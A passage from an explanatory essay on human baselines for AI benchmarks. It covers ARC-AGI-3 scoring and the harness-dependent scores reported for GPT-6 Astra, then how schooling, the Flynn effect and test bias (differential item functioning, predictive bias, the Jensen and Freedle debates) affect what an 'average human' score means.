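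At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026, three weeks later, the baseline became the median player's result and the maximum level score rose from 1 to 1.15. One reason ARC Prize gave was that in at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly that could rule out the shortest route, so a very fast baseline partly reflected lucky guesses. It had also seen people beat the baseline by a wide margin on most levels and still finish below 100% because of one slow level. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

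The new baseline is still not the median of everyone who played, because it leaves out people who failed the level. ARC Prize ranks those who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle result, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even. In an invented example, ten people play a level and seven complete it, in 20, 22, 30, 34, 40, 55 and 80 actions. The baseline is 34, so an AI that needs 40 does worse than the baseline.

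| Baseline | Actions | AI's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 22 | 30% |
| Median of the seven who completed the level | 34 | 72% |
| Median of all ten, with the three failures ranked last | 55 | 115% |

The AI is slower than the first two baselines and faster than the third. If six of the ten players had failed, there would be no third baseline, because the median player would not have finished the level. This happens on the final level of the 15 public games that fewer than half of the players finished.

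Leaving out the failures matters most on late levels. Players unlock levels in order, so weaker players drop out and the baseline describes a smaller, more able group as the weights increase. In the public game that two of 14 people completed, the rule would set the final baseline at the slower of those two. ARC Prize's documentation calls this "typical proficient human performance", which is fair if the emphasis is on "proficient".

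Ordinary averages can also leave people out. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 to 233 online workers. The reported average of about 80% covers only the 220 who solved more than ten puzzles. If the other 13 had averaged 10%, the average for all 233 would have been about 76%. Excluding people who might not have been trying is reasonable, but such a rule can also exclude people who tried and failed.

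The human lead in March 2026 didn't depend on the choice of statistic. The best AI system in the technical paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize stopped a system once it had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a system that completed a game scored at least 4% on it. A system averaging 0.5% therefore can't have completed more than one game in eight, while at least about two in ten testers had completed each game.

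### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Six months later the lead had gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a new model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what information it retains. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's harness preserved Astra's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness.

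Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticises the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The older model had used the standard harness, in which Astra's best score was 62.7%. This objection to the comparison between models is sound, but it is less clear that the standard harness is the right one for comparing models with people, since human players can remember what they were thinking a minute earlier without writing it down. ARC Prize now reports both results.

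With OpenAI's harness, Astra beats the testers on any of these statistics. It must have finished every game to score 99.9%. Missing the final level of a ten-level game, for instance, would lose 10/55 of that game's score and lower the average for the 55 games in the semi-private set by 0.33 points. At its highest reasoning setting, where it scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline excludes everyone who failed, so a comparison with all the testers would favour Astra even more.

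The 62.7% is harder to interpret. It can't be compared directly with the 42% of plays in which people completed a public game, because it also depends on speed and comes from harder games. The testers' average under the formula used to score the AI is missing. One critic roughly estimated it from the published graphs at between 40% and 80%, so 62.7% could be above or below the average human.

Comparing cost instead of actions would reverse the result. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each win. At the 42% success rate of the public games, that comes to about $35 per completed game, a tenth of Astra's cost.

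ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

### Average at everything

The first ARC-AGI-3 baseline took the second-best result on each level separately, so it could combine the play of several people. Few people are consistently good, or consistently average, across a whole series of tests, so someone could be far ahead on most levels and still score below 100% against this baseline.

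In the classic demonstration, *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) examined ten body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel and found that no man was about average on all ten. In *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) applied an updated version of the method to two newer databases, counting roughly the middle 25% to 30% of people on each measurement as average.

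Daniels' result is what probability predicts. If "average" means the middle 30% and the ten measurements are unrelated, a person has a 0.3¹⁰ chance of being average on all of them, so the expected number among 4,063 people is 0.02. Real measurements are related; for example, tall men tend to have long arms. But even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step), the expected number would be only about 0.2.

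An AI that "beats the average human" needs to be above the middle, not near it, which is easier. It is still uncommon for one person to manage this on many abilities at once. Suppose there are ten abilities whose scores are jointly normal, which means that each score follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If the median on each ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a person's score on ability *i* can be written as:

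score on ability *i* = √0.5 × *G* + √0.5 × *Sᵢ*

Here *G* is a general component that affects all ten abilities, and *Sᵢ* affects only one. The eleven components (*G* and the ten *Sᵢ*) are independent draws from the same bell curve. Any two scores share only the *G* term, which gives them the required correlation of 0.5.

A person is above the median on ability *i* when *G* + *Sᵢ* is greater than 0, which means *Sᵢ* is greater than −*G*. They are above the median on all ten when −*G* is smaller than all ten values of *S*. Because the bell curve is symmetrical around 0, −*G* has the same distribution as *G*. So −*G* and the ten values of *S* are eleven independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −*G* is the smallest is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9%.

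If ten abilities were unrelated, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be 1 in 1,024. With correlations of 0.3 between the abilities, it would be just under 4%. It would reach 50% only if the abilities were perfectly correlated.

By the same argument, −*G* is equally likely to take any place in the order, so 1 person in 11 is above the median on none of the abilities, 1 in 11 on exactly one, and so on up to all ten. Nine people in 11 are above the median on some abilities and below it on others. A system exactly at the median on all ten would therefore be unlike most people. Ten people in 11 would also beat it on at least one ability, since only those below the median on all ten never do.

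Averaging the abilities first can hide such weaknesses. A system at the 99th percentile on nine of these abilities and at the 10th percentile on the last one would have a higher average score than 99.6% of people, even though 90% of people are better than it at the last one. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose reporting a separate percentile for each of ten areas, which would keep that weakness visible.

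## How much do schooling and historical period change test scores?

People who spent longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but not necessarily because education raised their scores. Children who already score well tend to stay at school longer, so the correlation would appear even if lessons had no effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers look for people who got more schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability. These cases, called natural experiments, sometimes arise from school-entry dates or changes in the law.

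### Birthdays and school-leaving laws

In a 1989 study of over 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12, Cahan and Cohen found that a year of school raised test scores about twice as much as a year of age. They separated the two effects by using the cutoff date for school admission. If schools admit children who turn six by 31 August, a child born that day starts a year earlier than one born the next day. When both take the same test at age ten, they are almost the same age, but one has had an extra year of school. Few children are born on those two days, so researchers use everyone in neighbouring grades. They estimate how much scores rise with each month of age within a grade, then measure the jump between the oldest children in one grade and the youngest in the next.

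Changes in the law provide a similar comparison. When a government raises the school-leaving age, some teenagers who would have left have to stay, whatever their ability. A third method is to compare people who had the same test score in childhood but went on to different amounts of education. This is weaker evidence because, as *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* points out, nobody assigned the extra education at random.

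*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 results from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people and converted every result to IQ points.

| Method | People | Average age when tested | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same childhood score, different amounts of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |
| Change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
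| School-entry cut-off | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |

The cut-off studies produced the largest gain partly because many of them used tests of school subjects. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests. The children in these studies were also still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain from changes in the law showed no sign of fading between the ages of 18 and 71. Correcting for disappointing results that researchers may have left unpublished lowered the three estimates to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points.

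The 1.2 points in the first row may partly reflect measurement error. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines this problem for higher education. Suppose future university students average 115 in childhood and everyone else averages 100, and one child from each group scores 110. The future student was probably a little unlucky, because most of that group score higher, and the other child was probably lucky. If 80% of the variation within each group reflects lasting differences, the best estimates of the two children's true levels are 111 and 108. On a later test, this three-point gap would look like an effect of university even if university had no effect.

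### Two more years of school in Norway

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Municipalities made the change in different years, so researchers can compare places that had just switched with places that hadn't. *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (Brinch and Galloway, 2012) makes this comparison for 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958, using the ability test that the Norwegian military gives at about age 19.

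The reform raised the men's average IQ by 0.60 points and their average schooling by 0.16 years. The schooling figure is small because most of them would have stayed at school anyway. If the extra schooling caused the whole rise in IQ, then:

gain per extra year of school = 0.60 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 3.7 IQ points

The plain correlation in the same data was 5.1 points per year of schooling, probably in part because abler boys stayed in school longer. The margin of error around the 3.7-point estimate is wide, from roughly 1.9 to 5.5. When Brinch and Galloway reran the analysis as if the reform had happened two years earlier or later, the effect disappeared, which suggests that they weren't merely picking up an existing trend.

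The reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum. Boys who would have stayed at school anyway may have benefited from better lessons, in which case the division above wrongly counts their gains as an effect of extra years. The 3.7 estimate is therefore less certain than the finding that the reform as a whole raised scores. It also applies to teenagers who would otherwise have left school at about 14, so it is weak evidence of how a further year would affect a university graduate.

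We also can't safely multiply these figures by many years of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up from one year to the next, and they suspect that the gains shrink. Studies from poorer countries do find large gaps between people with more and less schooling. *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood* followed children in Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa, and found that adults who had reached a set level of schooling scored 9 to 16 IQ points higher than those who hadn't. Schooling still predicted adult IQ after the researchers adjusted for childhood IQ, but this kind of adjustment is the weaker method in the first row of the table.

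### The Flynn effect

Average scores also change from one generation to the next. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn documented that people were answering more questions correctly than earlier generations had on the same tests. This rise is now called the Flynn effect. Two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* put it at about three IQ points per decade over the past century, and in some countries it reached seven or eight.

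Test publishers reset the average to 100 each time they update a test's norms, which hides the rise in scores. Suppose adults averaged 30 out of 60 on a reasoning test in 1990 and 36 in 2020, with a standard deviation of 10 both times. Someone who gets 33 right has an IQ of 104.5 on the 1990 norms and 95.5 on the 2020 norms. An AI system that also got 33 right would score above the average human of 1990 but below the average human of 2020.

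*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared results for 186 Americans who took both the fourth and fifth editions of the Wechsler adult test, on average four weeks apart. Half took the older edition first and half took the newer one first, to balance the benefit of practice. Their average IQ was 101.6 on the older edition, with norms from 2007 and 2008, and 99.7 on the newer one, with norms from 2023. The difference suggests that the population's performance rose by only 1.2 points per decade, well below the traditional estimate of three. But the newer edition calculates IQ from seven subtests instead of ten, which may explain part of the slowdown.

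A difference this small can decide whether someone is executed. Courts in the United States may not execute people with an intellectual disability. When psychologists assess IQ in these cases, they have usually subtracted 0.3 points for every year since the test's norms were collected. Winter and colleagues describe a man on death row who scored 80 in 2024 on a test whose norms were more than 16 years old. His state required an adjusted IQ of 75 or below for this exemption. The usual correction gave him exactly 75, but a correction of 1.2 points per decade would have given him 78.

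Scores rose much more on some kinds of test than on others. Flynn's early international comparisons found especially large gains on abstract puzzles such as Raven's matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) report in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* that Swedish conscripts' scores on spatial tasks rose between the 1970s and early 1990s, while their scores on verbal tasks stagnated. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found a different pattern among about 200 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers. Their largest gain between 1992 and 2007 was in verbal arithmetic, while their scores on verbal analogies fell between 1992 and 2016.

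### Falling scores

In several rich countries, the rise has stopped or reversed. Average scores of Norwegian conscripts began to fall with men born after 1975. Finnish conscripts' scores rose until 1997 and then declined, and Danish scores stagnated or fell from the 1990s. By contrast, *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* reports that the scores of 11-year-olds rose by about 1.4 points per decade of birth.

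One proposed explanation for the decline was genetic: less intelligent parents were having more children, or the population had changed in some other way. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, tested this by comparing brothers with the same parents. If the decline came only from changes in which families had children, brothers born at different times would show no such trend. Scores among brothers followed both the earlier rise and the later fall, so the main causes must be environmental. Comparing brothers does not identify which part of the environment was responsible.

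The tests may also have become outdated. The Norwegian conscript test consists of arithmetic, synonyms and figure puzzles, and has changed little since 1954. As words fall out of use, fewer young people will recognise them, even if they are as good at learning vocabulary as their parents were. The test then lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it doesn't measure the same ability in the same way across generations. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that a 2025 study by Nordmo and colleagues attributed much of the Norwegian pattern to such changes in what the test measures, and to people specialising in different skills. They add that a flawed test doesn't rule out a real decline.

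A national trend can also hide opposite trends among different groups. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents on a reasoning test. Scores rose by 2.3 points per decade among 13-year-olds and fell by 1.7 among 18-year-olds. They rose among adolescents with an IQ above 130 and fell among those below 70. Subtracting the same number of points from everyone's score would be wrong for most of these groups.

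### Did ability rise, or skill at tests?

The rise in scores is unlikely to be entirely a rise in intelligence. At three points per decade, the average person of 80 years ago would score 76 on today's norms. On a bell curve, about a third of that generation would score below 70, a level associated with intellectual disability. Yet they ran farms, businesses and governments. Flynn concluded that the tests measured something narrower than intelligence.

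The uneven gains support him. If one general ability had risen, scores should have improved most on the tests that depend on it most, and they shouldn't have fallen on some tests while rising on others. Schools also teach habits that help with tests, such as sorting things into abstract categories, working under time pressure and guessing when unsure. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that knowledge learned at school can improve people's strategies and test-taking skills, which would raise their scores even on reasoning tests that require no school knowledge.

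There are also good reasons to think some of the gain was real. Researchers have proposed better nutrition, less childhood disease and less exposure to lead as causes of the Flynn effect, and each could improve how well people think. Schooling places heavy demands on memory and reasoning, and may strengthen them. Brinch and Galloway calculated that the Norwegian reform's 0.6 points made up more than a third of the 1.6-point rise in IQ between men born in 1950 and men born in 1958. The true share is probably a little lower, because about a quarter of the men lived in places that adopted the reform before or after those years. But the military test included arithmetic and vocabulary, so this result could reflect better reasoning, more knowledge or both.

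Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't settle whether schooling raises general ability either, because nearly all the studies they reviewed reported scores on particular tests and not an estimate of general ability. They also found no study of whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their work or health, as one would expect if the points represented greater ability. There is strong evidence that schooling raises test scores, but much weaker evidence that it raises general ability.

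### Arithmetic in Indian markets

A study of Indian children shows that school-style test scores can be far from what people can do. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children from nearby schools in Delhi with no selling experience. Most of the market children were also enrolled in school.

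The researchers first sent undercover shoppers to the market stalls to ask for unusual quantities, so that the children couldn't rely on memorised prices. A shopper might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 rupees for the potatoes and 21 for the onions, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the children gave the right total by their second try, and most did it in their heads.

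The same children then took a standard Indian school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could do two-digit subtraction. Only 3% solved a new division problem when the researchers read it aloud, so reading wasn't the main obstacle. In Delhi, 15% of market children passed the written division test, compared with 56% of the schoolchildren.

In a later round, the researchers gave both groups a school-style word problem about shopping at a market. A boy takes 200 rupees to a market where peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the children had to work out how much money he had left, which was 137 rupees. Without pen and paper, 36% of the market children solved it at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren. After a hint and a second attempt, the figures were 50%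 and 5%.

Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no clear difference to either group. Encouraging the market children, or letting them start with market problems, reduced their stress but didn't improve their subtraction. Many market children broke up awkward sums, a method the schoolchildren lacked. To multiply 43 by 11, for example, they multiplied 43 by 10 and added 43. Many schoolchildren instead wrote out long additions, and some drew tally marks and counted them.

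The ban on pen and paper mattered a great deal, however. When the Delhi researchers described imaginary sales to the children and allowed paper and unlimited time, the schoolchildren got 96% right and the market children 76%. The schoolchildren's 1% result therefore shows only that they couldn't do such a sum in their heads. Mental arithmetic is more necessary for a market trader, whose customers won't wait for written calculations, than for a child who has paper.

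The study also can't show that market work caused the difference. Child labour is illegal in India, so no list of working children exists, and the researchers used a convenience sample. Children who were bad at sums may never have been allowed to handle money. The Delhi market children had also completed about a year less school on average. Still, market children who were enrolled in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal. One would expect this if school mainly taught them school-style sums.

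These results make "average arithmetic ability" ambiguous. On spoken subtraction and division without a story, with paper allowed, the market children got 45% right and the schoolchildren 59%. Imagine a test that mixes these sums with problems like Vishal's, and let *s* be the share of school-style sums:

market children's average = 45*s* + 36(1 − *s*)

schoolchildren's average = 59*s* + 1(1 − *s*)

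If half the questions are school-style, the market children score 40.5% and the schoolchildren 30%. If 90% are school-style, the schoolchildren score about 53% and the market children 44%. The two groups tie when the share of school-style questions, *s*, is about 0.71. Whoever chooses the mix of questions therefore determines which group scores higher. An AI developer who took a baseline from schools using only school-style questions would learn nothing about the market children's skill.

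Even an ordinary school mathematics test partly measures reading ability. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) re-examined a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools to a full or a reduced version of a reading programme. Children in the full programme later scored higher in mathematics, and their better reading accounted for about half of this gain. The state's mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, so a child who read better could score higher without being better at calculation.

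### A baseline needs a date and a schooling profile

A baseline can go out of date because adults' skills change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests literacy and numeracy in its Survey of Adult Skills. The round published in December 2024 covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Compared with a decade earlier, average literacy had risen significantly only in Denmark and Finland, and had stayed level or fallen everywhere else. Average numeracy had risen in eight countries.

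Between 2017 and 2023, the average literacy score of adults in the United States fell from 271 to 258, and their average numeracy score fell from 255 to 249, on scales from 0 to 500. An AI system that scored 265 in literacy would be below the average American adult of 2017 but above that of 2023. The average can fall without anyone's skills getting worse, because young people enter the tested age range, older people leave it, and migrants arrive.

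A country's average test score depends partly on how many of its adults finished school. Suppose adults who finished secondary school average 60 on some test and those who didn't average 45. The overall average is then 57 in a country where 80% finished and 51 in one where 40% did. An AI system that scores 54 is below average in the first country and above average in the second, even though adults with the same education score the same in both.

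Differences in schooling may explain much of the 7- or 8-point gap between the Mexican and American versions of the Wechsler test. At 2.1 points per year, the estimate from changes in the law, the American adults' four extra years of schooling would produce a gap of about 8 points. This calculation is only suggestive, because it assumes that the yearly gains add up and that Mexican and American schools have the same effect.

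A baseline labelled "average adult" should therefore state when researchers tested people, where those people lived and how much schooling they had. If researchers test enough people at each level of education, they can also publish the average for each level, and others can then recalculate the overall average for a population with a different mix. This recalculation can't correct an old baseline for changes since the testing date. People with the same number of years at school may score differently a generation later, so researchers have to test people again to account for those changes.

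## How do researchers tell whether a test is biased against a group?

A test is biased against a group if its members get lower scores than equally able people from other groups. A lower average doesn't prove this, because the groups may really differ in the skill the test measures. Children who leave school at 12 will probably grow up worse at written arithmetic than children who stay until 16, and an unbiased test will show that difference. Equal averages don't prove that a test is fair either. Suppose group B is more able and would average 55 on a fair test, while group A would average 50. If confusing wording lowers group B's average by five points, both groups average 50 and the bias can't be seen in the averages.

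Bias also distorts human baselines for AI. If a test understates some test-takers' ability, the human average is too low and an AI system can beat it more easily.

### Comparing people of equal ability

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, apply measurement invariance to one question at a time. For a question marked right or wrong, it means:

chance of a correct answer, given ability and group = chance of a correct answer, given ability alone

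The equation has to hold for every group at every level of ability. Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group must not help us predict their answer. Groups may still differ in average ability, and two equally able people may still give different answers.

Few tests meet this standard exactly, so psychologists also use weaker forms of invariance. Some of these separate a question's difficulty from its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

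| Form of invariance | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which ability | The general structure of the test |
| Metric | The above, and each question's discrimination | How ability relates to other things, such as age, within each group |
| Scalar | The above, and each question's difficulty | Average ability |
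| Partial | Discrimination and difficulty, but only for some questions | Average ability, if those questions really are unbiased |
| Approximate | Nothing exactly, but all differences must be small | Average ability, with some extra uncertainty |

### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for people in one group than for equally able people in another. The simplest item response model, the Rasch model, shows the size of the effect. It sets the chance of a correct answer at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

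Suppose two people both have ability 0, and a question has difficulty 0 for group A but 1 for group B, perhaps because it contains a word that is rare in group B's dialect. The person from group A has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the person from group B has a 27% chance.

If a 40-question test includes five such questions, the person from group B would lose an average of 5 × (0.50 − 0.27), or about 1.2 points. With a standard deviation of 7 points, that is about 2.5 IQ points. If half the people in an AI baseline belonged to group B and everyone had ability 0, the human average would be about 0.6 test points too low.

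Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they often match people by total score instead. Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, describes how this works at ETS, the organisation that develops the SAT, an American university admissions test. Analysts calculate how many people in group B would have answered a question correctly if they had done as well as people in group A with the same total score. They then subtract this from the number who actually did. Here is an invented example with only two score levels:

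| Total score | Share of group B at this level | Correct answers in group B | Correct answers in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| High | 40% | 70% | 80% |

Overall, 52% of group B answer correctly, compared with the 62% we would expect from group A's results, so the DIF is −10 percentage points. If 20% of group A have low total scores and 80% have high ones, then 74% of group A answer correctly, and the raw gap between the groups is 22 points. DIF accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 12 arise because a larger share of group A has high total scores.

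DIF alone doesn't make a question unfair. Burton and Burton give the example of science questions that require some mathematics. Women and non-Asian minority students in the United States take fewer advanced mathematics courses on average, and sometimes find these questions unusually difficult. Test developers avoid such questions when they can, but keep them when the science requires the mathematics. The same amount of DIF would be unfair if it came from an obscure word unrelated to science.

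### When every question has the same bias

Matching people by total score doesn't work if the whole test is biased. In 1972 the psychologist Robert Williams created the Black Intelligence Test of Cultural Homogeneity, which asks for the meanings of 100 words then used in Black American communities. He gave it to 100 Black and 100 white high-school pupils in St Louis, half from poorer families and half from middle-income ones. The Black pupils averaged 87 out of 100 and the white pupils 51.

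Williams's result shows that test writers can create a large gap, and decide which group scores higher, by choosing words that one group knows better. It doesn't show that ordinary intelligence tests are biased, because Williams chose his words for their cultural content, which the writers of ordinary tests usually try to avoid doing. It also doesn't show that the Black pupils were more intelligent. The test may fairly measure how well people know this vocabulary, and is biased only if someone uses it to measure intelligence.

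A search for DIF could miss a bias that affects every word equally. If we treat everyone within each group as alike, then under the Rasch model the two averages could mean either that the white pupils' ability was about 1.9 units lower or that every word was about 1.9 units harder for them. The model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so both explanations predict the same answers. If every word had the same bias, Black and white pupils with equal total scores would do equally well on each word, and no word would show DIF.

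*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) also shows, for a more general model, that DIF and a difference in ability can't be separated without further assumptions. Researchers usually assume that certain questions, called anchors, are unbiased, and use them to compare the groups' ability.

Wallin and Huang give an example where this assumption is wrong. Questions 1 to 3 are equally difficult for people of the same ability in either group, but question 4 is 0.6 units easier for one group and question 5 is 0.8 units easier for that group. An analyst who uses question 5 as the anchor will overestimate that group's ability by 0.8 units and wrongly conclude that questions 1 to 3 are biased against it. The correct and incorrect explanations fit the answers equally well. Choosing the explanation with the smallest total difference in difficulty between the groups would give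 the right result here, but only because most of the questions are unbiased.

### Predictive bias

Since the answers alone can't reveal a bias that every question shares, researchers also look at how people do later. To check for predictive bias, they use one formula to predict everyone's later results from their scores. Under a definition that Cleary proposed in 1968, the test is biased if the predictions are consistently too high or too low for one group. Suppose the formula predicts a university grade of 2.8 for anyone who scores 1,000. If women with that score average 3.0 and men average 2.6, the prediction is too low for women and too high for men.

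SAT scores tend to underpredict women's university grades, according to Santelices and Wilson (2015) in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*. The scores tend to overpredict the grades of Black and Hispanic students. By Cleary's definition this overprediction is a bias, but it tends to make these applicants look like stronger students than their university grades later show. Dorans adds that high-school grades overpredict Black students' results even more than the SAT does.

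A test can fail Cleary's standard even if every question is fair, because scores include random error. If two people have the same score but come from groups with different average abilities, the one from the lower-scoring group was probably luckier. The same score therefore predicts a slightly worse result for that group. Researchers have also suggested that students from different groups have different experiences at university, or differ in ways that neither test scores nor school grades capture. They haven't settled which explanation accounts for the SAT results.

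### Jensen's case that IQ tests were not biased

The best-known defence of intelligence tests is a 1980 book by the American psychologist Arthur Jensen. Black Americans' average IQ was then about 15 points below white Americans'. In 1969 Jensen had caused a fierce controversy by suggesting that genes might partly explain the gap, and some critics replied that the tests were culturally biased. In the book, he set aside the cause of the gap and examined only whether the tests were valid.

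Jensen argued that standardised intelligence tests were equally valid for all English-speaking people born in the United States. The tests predicted how both Black and white Americans would perform at school, at work and in the armed forces. The questions also had the same order of difficulty for both groups. Black Americans did slightly better on verbal tests than on non-verbal ones, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar vocabulary caused the gap in scores between the groups. A 1999 review of newer data supported his conclusions.

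Finding the same order of question difficulty in both groups can't rule out a bias that affects every question equally, because the order would stay the same if every question were one unit harder for Black test-takers. Cuppello, Zibarras and Corr (2025), in *Factors Related to Mean Score Group Differences on Cognitive Ability Tests*, also note that later research found significant limitations in the methods used to argue that bias didn't cause the gaps. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard accepted that bias couldn't explain away the difference between Black and white Americans, but argued that the evidence didn't show that the tests were completely free of bias.

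Another objection is that the later results may be biased too. Suppose a Black and a white applicant would both do work that deserves a rating of 60. An unfair test gives the white applicant 60 and the Black applicant 55, and a prejudiced supervisor later gives their work the same ratings. The scores predicted both ratings perfectly, so Cleary's method finds no bias, although both the test score and the rating were unfair to the Black applicant. For this to explain all of Jensen's evidence, the two biases would have to be about the same size in schools, workplaces and the armed forces, so the objection is weaker against the whole body of evidence than against a single study.

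Poverty and poor schooling can lower both test scores and later performance. The test may then be unbiased and its predictions accurate, even though the gap between groups comes from unequal opportunities. Jensen's evidence about prediction is compatible with this explanation and doesn't support a genetic one.

How people experience a test may also contribute to group differences. Cuppello and colleagues reviewed 225 papers and found that group differences were related to familiarity with the subject, self-confidence and stereotype threat, which is worse performance caused by a negative stereotype about one's group. They acknowledge that some researchers think its effects have been overstated. They also describe a 2001 review by Hough and colleagues, which found that differential item functioning (DIF) generally had only a weak effect on total scores.

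### Hard and easy questions on the SAT

In 2003 Roy Freedle claimed that the SAT was biased against Black students. He compared Black and white students with the same verbal score and found that white students tended to do better on the easy questions and Black students on the hard ones. Kulick and Hu (1989), in *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty*, had already found a link between DIF and difficulty on the SAT. According to Education Week (2010), Freedle's explanation was that easier words tend to have several meanings, some of which may differ between white middle-class communities and disadvantaged Black ones.

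Freedle proposed giving universities an additional score for minority students, based on only the harder half of the questions. He estimated that this would raise some students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points and reduce the average gap by a third.

Dorans found a serious error in these calculations. Freedle had divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted a question, not by everyone who took the test. If 100 students take the test, 50 attempt the last question and 40 get it right, Freedle's method gives a success rate of 80% instead of 40%. Correcting the error greatly reduced the benefit of the new score. A test made up of hard questions is also bad at distinguishing between weaker students, because they all tend to get low scores.

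Guessing could produce part of the pattern. On a very hard multiple-choice question, most students in both groups have to guess, so their success rates are similar. The Rasch model doesn't allow for guessing, so it predicts a larger gap, and the question appears to favour the lower-scoring group. *The interaction of ability differences and guessing when modeling DIF* (2015) confirms that large differences in ability can make unbiased questions appear biased in this way.

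Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, tested Freedle's claim on newer data from California. They found the pattern again for Black students, though less often than Freedle had reported, but not for other minorities. The strongest correlation between DIF and difficulty, ignoring its sign, was 0.41, but it was only 0.14 in another sample of students who answered the same questions with the sections in a different order. These samples included only about 900 Black students, so the results could vary considerably by chance.

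Dorans, who worked for ETS, recalculated the correlation for 28,753 Black and 227,931 white students nationwide who had taken the same questions. He emphasises a correlation of 0.18, which he got by measuring difficulty as the share of Black students who answered correctly. Santelices and Wilson had used the share of all students, and on that measure Dorans's table gives 0.29. The pattern in this edition was therefore stronger than the 0.18 suggests. Its practical effect was still small, since no question had DIF of more than 9 percentage points. In a 1994 edition, the correlation was only 0.02 when difficulty was measured among Black students.

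Researchers still disagree about what causes the correlation between differential item functioning (DIF) and item difficulty. In *On the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty* (2012), Santelices and Wilson used a method that better separates DIF from differences in ability, and concluded that the correlation wasn't merely a statistical artefact. Bolt and Liao proposed in 2021 that it was an artefact. Simulations in the *Supplement to Bolt Liao* (2025) produced the correlation on average when the groups differed substantially in ability, but it also seemed to depend on some questions having real DIF.

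Even a real pattern wouldn't show that Black students' total scores were too low. Because analysts match students by total score, a group's advantages on some questions roughly cancel its disadvantages on others. A better test of Freedle's proposal is whether his new score predicts later results more accurately. Santelices and Wilson tested this in 2015, using data on graduates of California's public schools and those who went on to the University of California. The new score did not predict results significantly better or significantly reduce overprediction.

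### Are PISA questions equally hard in every country?

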